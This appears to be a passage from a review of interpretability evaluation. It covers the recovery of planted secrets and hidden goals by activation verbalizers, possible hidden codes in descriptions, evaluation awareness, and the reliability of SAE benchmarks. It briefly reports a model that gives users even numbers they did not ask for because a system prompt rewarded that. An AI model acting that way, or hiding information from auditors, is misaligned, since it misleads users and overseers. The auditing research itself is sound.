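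Other planted secrets have been easier to recover. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wider mix of tasks, including predicting the text before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle had learned only from the model as it was before the secret training, so its own weights couldn't have contained the planted fact. The score may be higher than Li and colleagues' zero because "moon" is an ordinary word that the oracle already knows, whereas the attributes in their hardest version were made up.

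Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study described biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned these biases and sometimes named the study, even for prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?". The NLA's training text included none of the documents.

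However, the NLA started as a copy of the model that had read the documents, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so the verbalizer could have drawn on its own memory of the study, as in Li and colleagues' reversed test. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but didn't mention reward models, which counts against a purely automatic recital. The source of the memory matters for a claim about what one activation contains, though it may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned.

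The result would be easier to interpret if the verbalizer had never learned the planted fact. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained for one model lose little explained variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Researchers could therefore train the NLA first and plant the fact afterwards.

### Private codes and invented claims

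An NLA could also learn a code that the reconstructor can decode but people can't read. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added that training for this reason, along with a penalty for drifting too far from the writing style it produced.

They then tested the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but this also removes real information.

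These tests make a code based on exact wording or order unlikely, but they can't rule out one based on subject matter. If a verbalizer mentioned chess whenever a sentence contained a negation, the French translation would mention chess too, and the reconstructor could still use the signal. The description would mislead a reader about the activation, and the paraphrase test wouldn't detect this.

Ordinary errors about the input are easier to detect, because researchers can compare the description with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that descriptions made about the input and judge whether they were true. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA correctly identified the topic but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that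 recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. They concluded that reconstruction is only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think the pattern shows that reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject rather than on whether it is true, since a false but related claim still helps. They add that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the test provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is planning to deceive".

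Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims directly. In the last 50 iterations of training, a judge rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Here too, the judge could check only claims about the text.

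### Editing the description

Claims about a model's plans or beliefs need an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

$$\Delta=\text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\text{AR}(z),\qquad h'=h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At sufficient strength, the edit worked about half the time, and the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no such effect in Opus 4.6.

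Because the direction $\Delta$ comes entirely from the two texts, it could push the model towards "mouse" even if the original description of the activation were wrong. To control for this, researchers could make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation and check whether adding the resulting direction works equally well.

A second experiment tested whether the edit does more than make the model more likely to say the new word. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the model then gave even numbers to users who asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, odd answers became more common than after a random change to the activation, although the edit didn't add the word "odd". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst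 and Geld reply that the model may respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original state was a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The same dispute arises over evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that a prompt is a test. NLA descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluation prompts than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. An experiment could separate the two explanations with prompts that look artificial but that the model has good reason to think are real.

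### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A description that explains behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour in response to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30.

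Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features. None of these tools improved its accuracy over reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The tools improved some predictions but made others worse.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

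This is consistent with the successes with planted secrets. An auditor looking for a hidden word or a fictional study needs to learn that the model contains it, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what depends on what. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about how the model would have behaved on a different prompt. If so, researchers would have to run the edited prompts even if they had a more accurate verbalizer.

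## Choosing tests for a new method

Suppose researchers invent a method that rewrites one MLP layer of a language model as 500 readable rules. Each rule adds a fixed vector to the layer's output when the layer's input passes a threshold along a particular direction. Each rule has a name, such as "a closing bracket is due". When the rules replace the layer, the model's top token matches the original model's on 98% of prompts.

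The easiest useful check is to replace the layer with its mean output and measure agreement again. If agreement is 70% with the mean output and 98% with the rules, the rules remove 28 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement that the ablation causes. If the mean output already gives 97%, the rules remove only one of three points, and most of the 98% agreement comes from layers the researchers didn't change.

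### From a claim to a test

The next test depends on what the researchers claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends stating exactly what one wants to infer before choosing a metric, because otherwise even a well-designed metric can validate structure no more meaningful than a random baseline's. Many researchers skip this step. In a 2026 paper also titled *Position*, Lin and Liu audited ten deliberately chosen interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers tended to offer scores such as faithfulness or ablation effects instead. Two people who coded 30 papers found the same pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

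The 98% figure could accompany at least four claims about the rules. The thresholds in the table are examples, since the right thresholds depend on how people will use the rules.

| Claim | Cheapest test that could refute it | Baseline | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs are the same | Compare top tokens and KL divergence on 300 inputs from each class that matters | The layer's mean output | More than 2% disagreement in any class, or no clear gain over the baseline |
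| The layer's output has the same content | Train simple classifiers for chosen concepts on the original layer's output, then apply them unchanged to the rules' output | The same number of random rules, with fitted output vectors | Accuracy falls by more than five points for any concept, or the random rules do as well |
| The steps are the same | In the original layer's input, replace the value along one rule's direction with its value from another prompt, and compare the change in output with the rules' prediction | Predictions from random rules | The predictions are no closer to the real changes than the baseline's |
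| The names are right | Have people or a language model predict from the names where each rule is active, including on near misses | The same names, shuffled | Precision or recall below 80%, or no clear gain over shuffled names |

It makes sense to compare outputs first, because this test is easy to run and a failure also counts against the claim about steps. The names need a separate test regardless of the other results.

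### What a sample of prompts supports

If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of finding no disagreement in $n$ random prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a perfect sample 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no disagreements in 50 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 6%. With no disagreements in 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no disagreements.

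The rules produced some disagreements, so their 98% agreement needs a confidence interval. If that is 49 matches out of 50, the true agreement could be from about 89% to almost 100%. If it is 294 out of 300, the range is about 96% to 99%.

These figures apply separately to each class of input. If the 300 prompts include three requests that the original model refuses, and the rules match it on all three, the upper bound on disagreement for refusals is still 63%. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) recommends reporting several measures of accuracy, such as the worst-case error, for each important subgroup instead of one average. The prompts must also be independent. Three hundred token positions from one document may all involve the same few names and phrases, so they are much weaker evidence than 300 separate documents.

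### Noise in benchmark scores

More elaborate metrics have other sources of error, such as the random choice of features to test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this error for SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs. He ran six of its evaluations five times each on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise.

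If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
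|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activity from written labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the metric in the last row, a second SAE would need to score almost twice as high before a researcher could call it better. Even the threshold for one-feature probing is larger than some published differences. In the experiments with frozen SAEs described earlier, the fully trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder on this metric. That difference would not be reliable from one run of each, but the experiments used three. The thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by a factor of up to about two among the four SAEs that Chanin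 checked.

The last two metrics in the table have a worse problem than noise, because their scores can fall as an SAE trains. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes the SAE worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. The tester removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than others. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. The perturbation score fell in all four when 50 or more features were removed. The correlation removal score fell in two of the four, even at the default setting of ten features.

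Which SAE scored best also depended on the metric. These four SAEs were deliberately very different, and the average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44. In a second set of four, the SAEs differed only in one training setting, and the average correlation was 0.08, so one metric's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's. Researchers usually need to choose between SAEs as similar as these. For nine of the 34 scores that Chanin computed on this second set, the best SAE was different under each of three training seeds.

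Reconstruction error was the most stable measure. In the first set, it varied about 14 times as much between SAEs as it did between checkpoints of a single SAE. For the best probing test, that ratio was five to seven. In the second set, reconstruction error ranked the four versions in the same order under every seed. But a repeatable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also needed SAEs whose quality he could compute.

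### Checking metrics against known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark that generates activations from 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space, with an average of 34 active at once. Many of the features form hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets a high recovery score if its learned vectors each closely match a different true feature.

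SAEs that use matching pursuit choose their active features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the lowest reconstruction error of the five types tested but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features even worse. They had learned to use accidental overlaps between features. Matryoshka SAEs had relatively poor reconstruction but the best recovery.

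Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark. Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of their four SAE types, with an average similarity of 0.309 between true features and their closest learned ones when 20 features were active. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, had 0.644. The two groups measured recovery differently and used different training settings, which may explain the conflict. Results on a model with known features can evidently depend on how researchers train and score the SAEs. Both groups did find that reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery.

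In the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this benchmark and compared their recovery with their scores on synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. Probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But probing couldn't separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features per probe, nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 on the simplest task, although their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

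At its default setting, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero with recovery. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation with recovery of 0.65 when ten features were removed, but −0.64 when 500 were. Chanin also built an artificial SAE with the true features and their exact activity, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did at the default setting. He recommends against using either metric.

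Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, that a method failing on their benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. The same caveat applies, because they acknowledge that nobody knows realistic values for settings such as how much the features overlap.

### What benchmarks and recent proposals require

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers circuits and causal variables. Its circuit score is based on ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so nobody can choose the one size at which a method looks best. MIB also fixes the inputs used for swapping values, keeps one test set private, and includes random circuits as a baseline and a small model with a known circuit.

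One method, which measures the exact effect of swapping each connection on its own, did well on one test and much worse on others. On GPT-2's "Mary and John" task, its error score was 0.02, the best of any method, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, its error was 0.49. In the model with a known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

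For causal variables, researchers submit features meant to correspond to a variable, such as the position of the right answer, and the benchmark scores them by interchange interventions. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. In a competition based on MIB, nonlinear methods improved substantially on earlier results, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Flexible mappings can also succeed on networks with random weights, as described earlier, so these methods need to be tested on such networks too.

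Neither suite fits the rule method exactly. One could treat the rules as SAE features and run SAEBench's probing and labelling tests on them, but those tests don't measure what a rule adds to the layer's output, as the results for frozen SAEs showed.

Several proposals from 2026 are broader. The framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside* has five dimensions:

- whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
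- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result survives new seeds, settings and paraphrases
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether people can use the explanation

Researchers who follow it first set success criteria and baselines, then report results on all five dimensions along with the method's failures. The rules' 98% score would count towards only the second dimension.

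*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes publishing each claim as a set of components, interventions and expected results that a program can check. It responds to the objection that some claims are too hard to define this precisely by asking researchers who can't run a required test to say so and estimate how uncertain their claim is. Current methods would have difficulty meeting such standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates SAEs, attention maps, probing and models built around named concepts for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power, and none clearly passes on all three.

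### The case against long batteries of tests

Running every test would take a lot of time and computing resources, though how much depends mainly on how often the tests are repeated. Most of the SAEBench evaluations in Chanin's audit took 20 to 40 minutes each on one high-end GPU, while training one of his larger SAEs took about 12 hours, so a single round of tests is quick by comparison. But scoring all the checkpoints took him 500 to 650 GPU-hours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that its framework could require too many resources for large studies, and studies with human participants are also slow.

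More tests also don't necessarily provide more evidence. Suppose each of two tests lets a bad method pass 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a bad method passes both 0.25% of the time, but if they share the same blind spot, it is still 5%. Chanin demonstrated a shared blind spot by shuffling the output vectors of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature added another feature's vector:

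| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, smaller set of datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Probing, larger set of datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Passing the first three tests is no evidence that the output vectors are right, and adding more tests like them doesn't change that. A researcher could run the same check on the rule method by shuffling the rules' output vectors and dropping any test of those vectors whose score stays the same.

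Running many tests also gives researchers more chances to report only the favourable results. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of passing a bad method, the method has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A group trying out an idea may only need to know whether to continue. The 98% figure and the mean-output baseline could be enough for that, provided the group claims nothing about the original layer's steps.

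### Failure criteria and intended use

Most of these objections apply to running many tests without deciding in advance which ones matter. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. If a claim then misses its threshold, researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one and call the result a success. Without a threshold, researchers whose rules failed an intervention test could weaken "the steps are the same" to "the rules capture important aspects of the layer."

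*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its thresholds, test inputs, seeds and statistics before each measurement, along with a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal later changes. It also set out in advance the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome. All three criteria in the first stage failed, and the paper reported the failures and used them to design the next stage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a similar standard for reports on whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

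Preregistration doesn't fix a poor metric. A researcher could preregister a threshold for spurious correlation removal, meet it honestly and still have a worse SAE than one that missed it. The thresholds may also have little theoretical basis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges.

The intended use helps with both problems, because it determines which errors matter and how many are tolerable. The checklist in another 2026 paper titled *Position*, on explainability research in general, likewise calls for faithfulness tests that match the stated purpose of the explanation. For the rules, three uses would lead to different plans:

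- A company that wants to run the rules in place of the layer needs only the output test, on the inputs its customers send. If it can accept one changed answer in a hundred, it needs at least 300 prompts from each important class, and more if any disagree.
- An auditor who reads the rules to find out what triggers a refusal needs the tests of steps and names, mainly on refusals and requests that narrowly avoid one. Disagreement about the next word of a recipe hardly matters.
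- An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the matching computation from the original model needs to make that change on a sample of prompts and check that the behaviour disappears while others remain. High agreement between the rules and the unedited model would not show this.
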